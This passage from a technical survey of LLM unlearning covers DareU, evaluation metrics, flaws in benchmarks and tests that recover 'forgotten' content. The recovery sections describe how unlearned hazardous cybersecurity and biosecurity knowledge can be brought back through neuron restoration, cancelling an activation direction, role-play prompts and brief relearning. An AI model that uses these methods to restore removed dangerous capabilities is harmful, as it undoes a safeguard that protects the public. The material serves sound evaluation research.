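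Some of that benefit may come from a weaker forget loss. In the objective as Wu and Zhou write it, an ordinary run adds up the loss over every token, hard selection adds it over a fifth of them, and soft selection uses weights that sum to 1 for each answer. For a 60-token answer, the forget loss therefore has a total weight of 60, 12 or 1. The retain penalty has a coefficient of 0.1 in each case, so it counts for relatively more when that total is small. This could explain better retention, but not why hard selection also forgot more. Wu and Zhou didn't test a random fifth of the tokens, which would have shown how much the choice of tokens matters. With WGA, raising the share of tokens selected from 20% to 60% made both forgetting and retention worse, which suggests that concentrating the update helps.

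Extraction strength also favours this approach. The score falls to zero if the model gets only the final word "1987" wrong, even though it may still give the year when asked another way. Wu and Zhou didn't test whether relearning brings the content back, and they warn that acting on so few tokens may leave traces of it.

Their theory also leaves the question open. It shows that selecting tokens improves the ratio of useful to harmful gradient, but it relies on a strong assumption about direction. The gradients of fact-carrying tokens must point, on average, only in directions that remove the knowledge, and the gradients of all other tokens must point only in perpendicular directions. If names and ordinary words share directions in the model, as superposition would suggest, the improvement could be much smaller.

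### Rewarding answers that a classifier can't trace

GUARD and TokenUnlearn change how strongly the data drive an existing loss. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, replace the loss. They consider a model fine-tuned on data from several owners, some of whom want theirs removed. If $\mathrm{DA}(i,y)$ estimates how likely it is that owner $i$'s data influenced an answer $y$, their method, DareU, solves

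$$\min_\theta \sum_{i\in\mathcal F}\mathbb E_{d\sim D_i}\big[\mathrm{DA}(i,y_d)\big],$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the set of owners leaving, $D_i$ is the data of owner $i$, and $y_d$ is the model's own answer to a question about example $d$. The target is always zero. The right target for a loss on the original answer differs between examples, because a retrained model can guess some answers much better than others.

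A small language model with a classification layer supplies the attribution score. It learns to predict which owner's data an answer came from, and on the original model's answers it was right 88% of the time. The training loop then works like this:

1. The language model answers a batch of questions from the forget set.
2. At regular intervals within each answer, the frozen classifier scores the text so far.
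3. The method converts each score $b$ into a reward of $\ln(1-b)/1.05$, cut off at −1. A score of 0.3 gives −0.34, and any score above 0.65 gives −1.
4. Each token's reward is the average up to that point, minus a penalty for moving away from the model that wrote the answer.
5. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, makes tokens more likely if they led to a higher reward than expected. It removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than 20% relative to the model that wrote the answer.
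6. On retained examples, a separate term penalizes any difference between the current model's predictions and those of the original. This is the retain regularizer.

Lu and colleagues made Llama-2-7B unlearn 10% of TOFU and one of the 20 subject categories in a collection of 8,000 scientific abstracts. The first four columns give word overlap with the original text, which should be close to the retrained reference's overlap.

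| Method | TOFU, forgotten | TOFU, retained | Abstracts, forgotten | Abstracts, retained | Time, TOFU / abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.908 | 0.901 | 0.825 | 0.895 | – |
| Retrained reference | 0.381 | 0.917 | 0.172 | 0.908 | 1,224 / 7,853 s |
| Gradient difference | 0.419 | 0.601 | 0.243 | 0.442 | 55 / 109 s |
| NPO | 0.286 | 0.318 | 0.522 | 0.642 | 137 / 49 s |
| DareU | 0.407 | 0.797 | 0.456 | 0.704 | 471 / 1,595 s |

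DareU gives the best balance on both datasets, and also did so on Qwen3-8B, but on the abstracts it remains far from the retrained reference. The NPO baseline is also weak because it uses only the forget set. In the GUARD experiments, NPO with a retain loss kept 78.5% overlap on retained TOFU questions, though the model there was trained differently.

The extra computation comes from generating answers token by token. DareU took more than three times as long as NPO on TOFU and more than 30 times as long on the abstracts, where peak memory reached 123 GB. Retraining took only 2.6 times as long as DareU on TOFU.

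A model can lower the classifier's score without losing the knowledge, for example by changing its phrasing or producing nonsense. In Lu and colleagues' results, the model that gradient ascent had reduced to gibberish scored 0.013 on average, compared with 0.324 for DareU. Minimising the score alone would therefore favour the broken model, and the penalties on changing the model have to prevent this. Lu and colleagues argue that their objective doesn't always favour nonsense, and give an example in which the classifier scored an original answer at 0.9998, a string of repeated words at 0.2824 and a retrained model's answer at 0.0061.

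To check whether DareU had merely learned to fool its classifier, Lu and colleagues scored its answers with two attribution methods that it hadn't trained against:

| Attribution method | Original model | After DareU |
|---|---|---|
| DareU's own classifier | 0.738 | 0.324 |
| A different text classifier | 0.820 | 0.423 |
| Watermarks hidden in the training text | 0.854 | 0.703 |

The second classifier's score fell almost as far as the first one's, so DareU isn't exploiting quirks of a single classifier. The watermark score fell much less. Much of the influence may remain, but the watermark score may also be hard to lower, since training directly against it brought it down only to 0.772. The comparison doesn't include scores for the retrained reference, which would show how low each measure should go.

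DareU does less well against membership inference. On the abstracts, the attack separated the removed texts from unseen ones with a score of 0.911 before unlearning and 0.880 after DareU, compared with 0.580 for the retrained model (0.5 is chance). DareU trains on answers the model writes, which left the unusually high probabilities of the original texts largely unchanged. DareU would therefore do very little for an owner who wants to hide that a model ever trained on their data.

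The classifier also limits where DareU can be used, because training it requires data from all the owners, labelled by source. A company that fine-tuned a model on its customers' records may have such data, but hazardous knowledge of the kind in WMDP has no single owner for the classifier to recognise.

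## Measuring forgetting and retained capability

Lu and colleagues' method, DareU, looks fairly successful when judged by word overlap but unsuccessful when judged by membership inference. Many other results in this field also depend on the metric, so it matters exactly what each one computes.

### Scoring a single answer

Answer accuracy is the share of forget-set questions that the model still answers correctly. If it gets 60 of 400 right, accuracy is 15%. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark. Free-form answers need a person or another model to judge them, so researchers often automatically compare the model's text with the original answer instead.

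Maini and colleagues give an example from TOFU in which the original answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". Suppose the unlearned model ends this ten-word sentence with "Romance" instead of "Historical Fiction", but would still predict "Fiction" if given "Historical". If each word counts as one token, three common metrics score this wrong answer at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1.

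ROUGE-L, the measure behind most of the word-overlap figures in this field, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. TOFU divides its length by the length of the original answer:

$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(a, f(q))}{|a|}=\frac{8}{10}=0.8,$$

where $a$ is the original answer, $f(q)$ is the model's answer to question $q$, and LCS is the length of that longest sequence. The score stays high because eight of the ten words are template. If the model answered only "Historical Fiction", it would be right and score 0.2. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on TOFU before it had seen any of the invented authors.

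Exact memorization supplies the correct earlier words at each position and checks whether the model's most likely next token is the original one:

$$\mathrm{EM}=\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|}\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_t P(t\mid q,a_{<i})=a_i\big]=\frac{9}{10}=0.9 .$$

The only miss is "Historical".

Extraction strength depends on how much of the answer someone has to supply before the model completes the rest perfectly:

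$$\mathrm{ES}=1-\frac{1}{|a|}\min\{k: f([q,a_{\le k}])=a_{>k}\}=1-\frac{9}{10}=0.1 .$$

Here the model needs nine of the ten words, so reproducing the template adds little to its score. The metric can also detect text that a model still remembers but refuses to give. A model that has learned to answer "I don't know" may still finish the original sentence when given the first few words, so extraction strength can stay high after refusal training.

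### Truth ratio and three kinds of forget quality

A model can stop producing an answer and still find it more plausible than the alternatives. TOFU's truth ratio tests for this by comparing a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the right answer with five wrong answers $\hat a$ written in the same style:

$$R=\frac{\tfrac15\sum_{\hat a}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}} .$$

The exponents adjust for length. If the paraphrase has a typical probability of 0.5 per token and the wrong answers average 0.1, the ratio is 0.2. If unlearning brings both to 0.2, the ratio rises to 1 and the model no longer favours the right answer. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for right/(right + wrong), which falls from 0.83 to 0.5 in this example. In that paper, a high truth ratio therefore indicates remembering instead of forgetting.

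TOFU's forget quality compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the retrained reference on the forget set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions,

$$D=\max_r\big|F_{\text{unlearned}}(r)-F_{\text{reference}}(r)\big|,$$

and forget quality is the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. With the 400 questions in TOFU's 10% forget set, a gap of 0.05 gives a p-value of about 0.70, and a gap of 0.15 gives about 0.0002. With the 40 questions in the 1% set, the same gap of 0.15 gives about 0.77. Forget quality on sets of different sizes is therefore not comparable, and a high value on a small set may only mean that the test had too little data to find a difference.

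Two other papers use the name for different quantities. WAGLE (Jia and colleagues) uses it for 1 minus the p-value of its test for a difference between forgotten and retained questions. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the relative fall in accuracy.

| Work | "Forget quality" | A score of 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | p-value, unlearned model against retrained reference, both on the forget set | No detectable difference from the reference |
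| Jia and colleagues | 1 − p-value, forget set against retain set, both on the unlearned model | A clear difference between forgotten and retained questions |
| Qian and colleagues | 1 − accuracy after / accuracy before | No forget question answered correctly |

A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 20% scores 0.75 on the last of these definitions. The definitions differ most when unlearning goes too far. A model that assigns much lower probability to every right answer than to the wrong ones scores near zero by Maini and colleagues' definition and near 1 by the other two.

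### Membership inference

The usual summary of a membership inference attack is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random forget example looks more like training data than a random text the model never saw. For an attack that uses the loss $\ell$, with $n_f$ forget examples and $n_u$ unseen ones, it is

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{n_f n_u}\sum_{i=1}^{n_f}\sum_{j=1}^{n_u}\mathbf{1}[\ell_i<\ell_j].$$

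If three forget examples have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, and three unseen examples have losses of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, the forget example has the lower loss in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and an AUC near 0 distinguishes the two groups as well as one near 1.

To penalize both errors, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, rescale the result against the retrained reference:

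$$s=1-\min\left(\frac{|\mathrm{AUC}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ref}}|}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ref}}},\,1\right).$$

If the reference has an AUC of 0.5, AUCs of 0.89 and 0.11 both give 0.22. WAGLE has no such correction. Its score rises as the attack becomes more confident that the forget examples were not in the training data, and a higher score always counts as better. NPO without a mask scored 0.99, but we would need the reference's score to tell whether that is the right amount of forgetting or too much.

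The attack also requires texts that were not used for training but are otherwise like the forget set. For TOFU, Dorna and colleagues generated new fictional authors with the same GPT-4 version and prompts as the original dataset. Comparable texts may not exist for a real person's medical record.

### Measuring utility

Utility covers several abilities that can fail separately. Retained answers, such as those about TOFU's other invented authors, are closest to the forget set. Related knowledge, such as facts about real authors or introductory virology, is the next closest. MMLU tests general knowledge, and MT-Bench tests whether the model follows instructions in a conversation, with a stronger model grading its replies out of 10. Zephyr-7B originally scored 7.33 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.10 after RMU and 5.48 after selective synaptic dampening.

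TOFU combines nine scores into its model utility: answer probability, ROUGE-L and a rescaled truth ratio, each on retained authors, real authors and world facts. It uses the harmonic mean,

$$\mathrm{MU}=\frac{9}{\sum_{j=1}^{9}1/u_j},$$

so that one very low score pulls the total down. Eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.1 give 0.45, while an ordinary average would give 0.72. All nine come from short factual questions, however, so the total can miss damage to other abilities.

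None of the nine scores covers replies to forget-set prompts either, so a model that answers those prompts with strings of repeated words can keep its full utility. Dorna and colleagues therefore add a fluency score, which uses a classifier to judge whether these replies are gibberish.

Averaging over people causes a similar problem when measuring forgetting. If 5% of the facts about 20 people remain, the model may have kept one fact about each person or every fact about one of them. For deletion requests, the score for the worst-protected person matters more than the average.

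### Correcting for guessing

Because guessing scores 25% on four-option questions, raw percentages understate how much a model has lost. In an invented run, accuracy on the forget questions falls from 64% to 30%, and MMLU falls from 58% to 50%. The raw scores have fallen by 53% and 14% of their starting values. The share of above-chance accuracy removed is

$$\frac{A_{\text{before}}-A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}-0.25},$$

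which gives 34/39, or 87%, for the forget questions and 8/33, or 24%, for MMLU. The unlearning worked better than the raw figures suggest, but it also cost nearly a quarter of the general knowledge that MMLU can detect.

Published results for RMU on Zephyr-7B, which Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reproduce, put numbers on the losses that the MMLU average hides:

| Questions | Before | After | Above-chance accuracy removed |
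|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity (to forget) | 63.7% | 31.2% | 84% |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% | 3% |
| MMLU, college biology | 68.1% | 63.2% | 11% |
| MMLU, computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% | 50% |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4% | 25.9% | 97% |

In relative terms, the loss in virology is larger than the loss on the biosecurity questions themselves.

The correction for guessing assumes that a model without the knowledge guesses evenly among the four options. Scores well below 25% break that assumption and do not indicate extra forgetting. On 400 questions, pure guessing should score between about 21% and 29% in 95% of cases. A model that refuses 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest scores about 10%. Gibberish also lowers the score when the test marks written answers, and a damaged model may guess unevenly by choosing the same letter every time.

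A low score can also mean that the model recognizes the right option and avoids it. Someone could then recover information by checking which options it rejects. Such avoidance could explain why Guo and colleagues' lookup edits left multiple-choice accuracy on basketball players at only 11%.

### Comparing methods at equal utility

Most methods forget more the longer they run and lose utility as they do so. Comparing them at their final checkpoints therefore mixes the quality of a method with the decision of when to stop. Two invented runs start from a utility of 0.60:

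| Passes | Method A, utility | Method A, forget questions answered | Method B, utility | Method B, forget questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 90% | 0.60 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 50% | 0.59 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 20% | 0.58 | 35% |
| 6 | 0.42 | 5% | 0.57 | 25% |

Whether A or B forgets more depends on the utility at which they are compared. At the final checkpoints, A answers 5% of the forget questions and B answers 25%. At 95% of the original utility (0.57), A still answers 50% and B only 25%. *CALIBURN* (2026) allows utility to fall by 15%, provided the method achieves over 80% of RMU's forgetting. With a floor of 85% (0.51), A would answer about 24%, by interpolation, and practically tie with B.

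Checkpoints rarely fall exactly on the floor. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, solve this by mixing the original weights $\theta_o$ with the unlearned weights $\theta$:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_o+\alpha\,\theta .$$

Mixing the original and unlearned models with a coefficient $\alpha$ gives the original model at $\alpha=0$ and the unlearned one at $\alpha=1$. Evaluators choose the largest $\alpha$ that keeps a set share of the original extraction strength on retained data, then compare extraction strength on the forget set. In the reported tests, both scores changed smoothly with $\alpha$, whereas small changes to training settings often made them jump. Mixing also needs no further training.

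Before this adjustment, gradient ascent forgot more than NPO but retained less, so neither was clearly better. The table gives Llama-2-7B's extraction strength after mixing (lower is better) on three sizes of TOFU's forget set.

| Method | 1% of authors | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.804 | 0.774 | 0.831 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.133 | 0.703 | 0.492 |
| Gradient difference | 0.029 | 0.339 | 0.098 |
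| Gradient ascent, penalty for changed predictions on retained data | 0.052 | 0.095 | 0.279 |
| Refusal training | 0.239 | 0.550 | 0.740 |
| NPO | 0.254 | 0.110 | 0.370 |
| RMU | 0.509 | 0.403 | 0.753 |

NPO beats plain gradient ascent on the two larger sets, but on two of the three sets it loses to gradient difference, which later papers often treat as a weak baseline. The adjustment is only approximate, since extraction strength on retained data ranged from 0.70 to 0.79, compared with 0.83 originally. Mixing also can't strengthen a run that stopped too early, only weaken an aggressive one.

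In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee and colleagues compare attribution methods with random selection using two summary measures based on mixing. They first unlearn until the model retains almost none of the forget set, then vary $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05.

MU95 is TOFU's forget quality at the point where model utility has fallen to 95% of its original value. It is on a logarithmic scale, where zero is a perfect match with the retrained reference and more negative values are worse. For example, if the original utility is 0.60, MU95 is measured at a utility of 0.57. If two neighbouring mixtures have utilities of 0.58 and 0.56 and log forget qualities of −9 and −5, interpolating between them gives an MU95 of −7.

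AUES, the area under the extraction strength curve, summarizes the whole trade-off. For each mixture it plots retain strength, which is the extraction strength on the retain set, against forget strength, which is 1 minus the extraction strength on the forget set:

$$\mathrm{AUES}=\int \mathrm{RS}\; d(\mathrm{FS}).$$

A curve through three points, with forget strengths of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0 and retain strengths of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, has two trapezoids under it with areas of 0.40 and 0.18, so its AUES is 0.58. Nearly a third of that area comes from the second trapezoid, where retain strength falls from 0.7 to 0.2, and nobody would deploy most of the models in that range. MU95 avoids this problem by using a single realistic point, but it depends on a p-value that changes with the size of the forget set. The two measures can disagree, so it helps to report both along with the curve.

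### How reliable the metrics are

Dorna and colleagues tested 12 forgetting metrics on 60 versions of Llama 3.2 1B that they had trained, half with the facts in TOFU's 10% forget set and half without. The facts appeared as the original questions, paraphrases or biographies. They trained some of the models without the facts on wrong answers or celebrity biographies instead, so that a metric couldn't separate the two groups by format alone. A metric's faithfulness is its AUC at separating the groups.

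The robustness test used about 400 unlearned models from eight methods. For each metric, it included only models that had at least 80% of their original utility and had forgotten the content according to that metric. The models' weights were then stored at 4-bit precision, or the models were trained on the forget set for one pass. If this training raises the metric by 0.2 on the retrained reference and by 0.5 on an unlearned model, robustness to relearning is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The larger increase suggests that the unlearned model had kept some of the content and the metric had missed it.

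These formulas penalize only rising scores. If quantization damages a model's writing and ROUGE-L halves from 0.4 to 0.2, the metric still counts as perfectly stable. Lee, Kim and Jo repeated the test on 150 unlearned models with a formula that penalizes changes in both directions,

$$Q=1-\frac{|m'-m|}{|m'|+|m|},$$

where $m$ and $m'$ are the scores before and after quantization. In this case, $Q$ is 0.67. They treated relearning in the same way. The overall scores in the table combine faithfulness with both kinds of robustness.

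| Metric | Faithfulness (2025) | Quantization (2025) | Relearning (2025) | Overall (2025) | Overall (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

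Extraction strength is the best of these five in both tests. Wang, Han and colleagues had reached the same conclusion by checking how well each metric's scores before an attack predicted its scores afterwards. They tested two models and four unlearning methods. The truth ratio separates the two groups of models best but changes a lot under relearning. This is a concern because TOFU's forget quality, and therefore MU95, depends on it. Both larger tests used a one-billion-parameter model and TOFU, so the ranking may differ for hazardous knowledge or novels. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the same kind of test to metrics for models that also process images.

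Lee, Kim and Jo also propose a metric that looks inside the model, the unlearning depth score. It uses activation patching between models. For each layer, they copy the hidden states of the retrained reference into the original model and record how far the log-probability of the answer falls, $\Delta_l^{\text{ref}}$. Then they do the same with the unlearned model's hidden states, which gives $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$. Over the layers where the first drop exceeds 0.05, the score is

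$$\mathrm{UDS}=\frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ref}}\,\mathrm{clip}\big(\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}/\Delta_l^{\text{ref}},0,1\big)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ref}}}.$$

If two layers have reference drops of 0.5 and 1.5 and unlearned drops of 0.1 and 0.9, the ratios are 0.2 and 0.6 and the score is 0.5. A score of 1 means the content is as absent from the unlearned model as from the reference, and a score of 0 means the original model can still recover all of it from the unlearned model's hidden states.

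This metric had the highest overall score in their test, 0.95. On this metric, one model trained to answer "I don't know" scored only 0.08. It scored 0.62 on yes/no questions but below 0.04 on names and book titles, so the refusals had left nearly all of those facts readable. The metric can't detect unlearning that goes too far, because its scores stop at 1. It works only where the answer is a short, identifiable phrase, and it needs a retrained reference model, although ranking models without one gave almost the same order.

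The ranking of unlearning methods can depend on which metrics are combined into the overall score. Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods after 27 tuning runs each. When the overall score combined forgetting, privacy and utility, SimNPO came first with 0.53 and gradient difference last with 0.009. When they left out privacy, gradient difference came first with 0.87 and SimNPO fell to sixth. Gradient difference had a forgetting score of 0.97, while the retrained reference model scored only 0.31, because a model that never saw an author can still predict much of the wording. Without privacy, the same formula would give the reference model about 0.47, and six methods would score higher than it even though they are supposed to imitate it.

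### Weaknesses in the benchmark questions

A reliable metric can still mislead if the questions are too easy to sort into forgotten and retained. Thaker and colleagues reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate sets of forget and retain questions. They then made small changes to the questions, without trying to attack the models.

Their first change joined two TOFU questions into one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A retrained model made up an answer to the first and answered the second correctly. A model trained to refuse declined both. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to spot forget-set questions, let both through, so the model named the forgotten author. Scores on the retained questions fell sharply for both methods. Gradient ascent's scores started lower but stayed stable.

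Another change replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the texts used to unlearn biosecurity knowledge. The right answer stayed the same, and the original model's accuracy generally rose. After RMU, accuracy over all subjects fell by 28 points, almost to chance. A version of RMU with extra adversarial training scored below chance in every category tested. This damage wouldn't appear in a standard MMLU score, but users would encounter it whenever a harmless question mentioned a virus.

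Thaker and colleagues also got near-perfect results on TOFU without changing any weights. They used a filter that searches the question and answer for a forgotten author's full name and, if it finds one, replaces the reply with a refusal. The filter blocked every forget question in the two smaller sets and 99.7% in the largest, and it left every retained answer intact. On WMDP, ECO's classifier relied on a phrase that the testing software adds before each question. The phrase often contains the word "college" for MMLU subjects but never does for WMDP. Without the phrase, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

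According to the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), any benchmark needs to check that the model holds the target content before unlearning, that the forget and retain sets don't overlap unnoticed, and that the individual questions are sound. DUSK, a newer benchmark in the survey, deliberately uses overlapping documents to test whether a method can remove what only the forget set contains while keeping what both sets share.

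Multi-step questions test whether a forgotten fact can still contribute to another answer. Qian and colleagues use GPT-4o to combine single facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter novels into six types of question. If the forgotten fact is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, the combined question asks on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France. Other types require the tested model to eliminate alternatives or to reason backwards from a false consequence. After GPT-4o writes the questions, another language model splits each one back into its parts, and the pipeline discards those whose parts don't match the original facts.

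The study tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows some results for Llama 3.1 8B as the percentage of the original accuracy that unlearning removed. The task-vector method fine-tunes the model on the content to be forgotten, then subtracts the resulting weight change.

| Method | Direct question | Chain of facts | Reasoning backwards | Elimination |
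|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0% | 82.8% | 88.6% | 33.3% |
| NPO | 71.9% | 60.6% | 26.8% | 31.4% |
| Task vector | 59.0% | 63.5% | 27.6% | 34.9% |
| RMU | 22.0% | 33.0% | 10.6% | 81.3% |

NPO appears to work on direct questions but removes only about a quarter of the model's accuracy on backward-reasoning questions. The order of difficulty depends on the method, though, since RMU lowers accuracy on elimination questions far more than on direct ones.

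The percentages are not adjusted for guessing or for questions whose wording gives away the answer. A model could guess "Europe" from a French-sounding name. Accuracy may also fall because unlearning damaged the model's reasoning rather than removing the fact. In one case, accuracy rose by 55% after unlearning. That is possible only if the original model answered fewer than 65% of those questions correctly, so the unlearning probably changed how the model handled the format. Scores for a retrained reference model on the same questions would distinguish between these explanations.

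### What to report for one run

Each score below should appear for the original model, the unlearned model and, if one exists, the retrained reference.

| Entry | Minimum to report |
|---|---|
| Data | Size and source of the forget, retain and evaluation sets; known overlap; share of forget questions the original model answered correctly |
| Update | Forget loss, utility constraint, number of weights changed, learning rate, steps, and number of settings tried |
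| Stopping point | Utility floor, the rule for choosing the checkpoint, and the full curve of forgetting against utility |
| Forgetting, original wording | Extraction strength, with the average and the worst-protected person or document |
| Forgetting, other wordings | Accuracy on paraphrased, multiple-choice and multi-step questions, corrected for guessing where there are options |
| Privacy, if the aim is to remove data | Membership inference AUC, with the type of attack and the source of the unseen texts |
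| Nearby utility | Accuracy on retained answers and on each closely related subject separately |
| General utility | MMLU corrected for guessing, an instruction-following score, and fluency on both forget and retain prompts |
| Mixed prompts | Retained answers when the prompt also mentions forgotten content |
| Recovery | The same forgetting scores after adaptive prompts, relearning and quantization |
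| Control | The same scores for an equally large random mask, tuned equally well |
| Spread | Number of random seeds and the standard deviation of each score |

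## Testing whether forgotten content can be recovered

When a model fails the forget questions, the content may be gone from its weights, or the model may still store it but not produce it in reply to those questions. Accuracy and word overlap don't distinguish these cases. Recovery tests try to distinguish them by changing the prompts, training the model a little more or compressing its weights, and then asking the questions again. Researchers should also run these tests on the retrained reference model, because it can guess some answers and learn from the extra training too. Only what the unlearned model recovers beyond the reference is evidence of hidden content.

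Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models whose developers had tried to remove the cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide it. The figures here come from a Chinese news report on the study, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (新智元, 2026). Some of the 23 models scored close to 25%, the level of guessing, when they had to pick a letter from A to D. Shone and Dunlap then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. A model without the knowledge would also rank some right answers first, by luck or because the other options are implausible, but probably not that many.

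The unlearning methods suppressed the answers in different ways. Some models disrupted their own processing when given cybersecurity text, including those that looked best on the standard test. With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method designed to resist tampering), the answer seemed to form in the middle layers and disappear near the output. In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some correct answers rank first again. With CUT and a method called K-FADE, cancelling a single direction in the activations raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Cancelling a direction adds no knowledge of hacking, so those answers must still have been in the weights.

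### Changing the prompt

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested six unlearning methods on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after training it on TOFU. Microsoft Research's post *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026) presents the study to a wider audience. Two of the methods change only the prompt, not the weights. Their forget quality fell to 0.006 or less when they had to hide 10% of TOFU's authors, so the team ran the recovery test only on the other four, which use fine-tuning. One of these, AltPO, lowers the probability of the original answer and rewards a plausible alternative.

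The test used eight kinds of prompt, from plain rewordings to role-play, on 40 questions about two forgotten authors. A separate language model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. Another model, trained on TOFU, scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the original answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Method | Forget quality before the test | Recovered, all eight kinds of prompt | Recovered, multiple choice only |
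|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% | – |

On this measure, unlearning lowered the success rate by only 3 to 15 percentage points. Which method looked best beforehand also made little difference, although forget quality is a weak test with only 40 questions.

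The recovery rates are probably too high, however. The comparison includes no retrained reference, and a threshold of 0.2 is low for TOFU, where most of an answer repeats the question. The scores correlated at 0.92 with ROUGE-L, which also counts those repeated words. When a person checked ten replies without seeing the scores, three of the automatic decisions were wrong. Two were plausible but false answers that had counted as recoveries, and the third revealed the fact but scored 0.19. In the paper's main example, a model with a forget quality of 0.999 correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, but a model that had never heard of this author might have guessed the same.

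Gupta and colleagues also translated the questions into seven languages without trying to trick the model. They counted a reply as a leak if its word overlap exceeded 0.3. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) met this threshold, with a rate of 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. If they compared replies with the English answers, a correct reply in Arabic would score close to zero. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that the facts are inaccessible in other languages.

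Across 320 pairs of question and prompt type, the scores for different unlearning methods were at most weakly correlated, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.29. A fixed list of prompts that recovers forgotten content from one model may therefore miss content that another model still retains.

### Training the model again

Further training usually recovers more forgotten content than prompting does. In Tian and Zhou's experiment, training on fifty forget examples almost completely reversed RMU. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report, describes hundreds of small experiments with many loss functions and ways of selecting weights. Nearly all of them raised the loss on the forget set, but fine-tuning typically restored accuracy almost at once.

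Training on forget examples can also put the answers back, which would make any model look as if it had hidden them. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a test in October 2024 that avoids this. They divide the facts into two parts, chosen so that learning one part doesn't help a model guess the other. After unlearning, they train on one part and test on the other. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* lists the four datasets:

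- the years of major events
- MMLU questions, with no subject in both parts
- WMDP questions, without duplicates or questions that test skills
- randomly generated birthdays, which the model first learns through fine-tuning

Every unlearning method that largely preserved the model's other abilities allowed at least 88% of the original accuracy on pretraining facts to return. For example, a model that originally answered 60% of four-option questions correctly would return to 52.8% at the 88% level. Since guessing alone gives 25%, the model would have recovered about 79% of its knowledge after correcting for guessing.

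According to the study's abstract on the website of MATS, a research training programme, tests on facts like the birthdays, which the model learned in a short fine-tuning stage, may overestimate how robust unlearning is. This is a problem for benchmarks such as TOFU, whose facts are also learned this way.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, also doubt the evidence that unlearning is shallow. They show that some recovery tests introduce enough new information to reteach the model the content, and that results differ greatly between tasks. Deeb and Roger's split addresses the first problem as long as the two parts are independent. Giving the retrained reference the same extra training, as Dorna and colleagues do, also helps.

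Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, try to make forgetting survive further training. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. Suppose the input is $(10, 1)$, where the 10 represents a feature common to most English text and the 1 represents a feature specific to a hazardous fact. An ordinary update acts ten times as strongly on the common feature, and later training on almost any related text could reverse that part. CIR removes the common directions from both the inputs and the output gradients before computing the update, which leaves the part specific to the fact. Like ReGLU, it selects directions instead of individual weights. Sondej and Yang tested CIR on WMDP facts in Llama-3.1-8B and measured accuracy after a fine-tuning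 attack.

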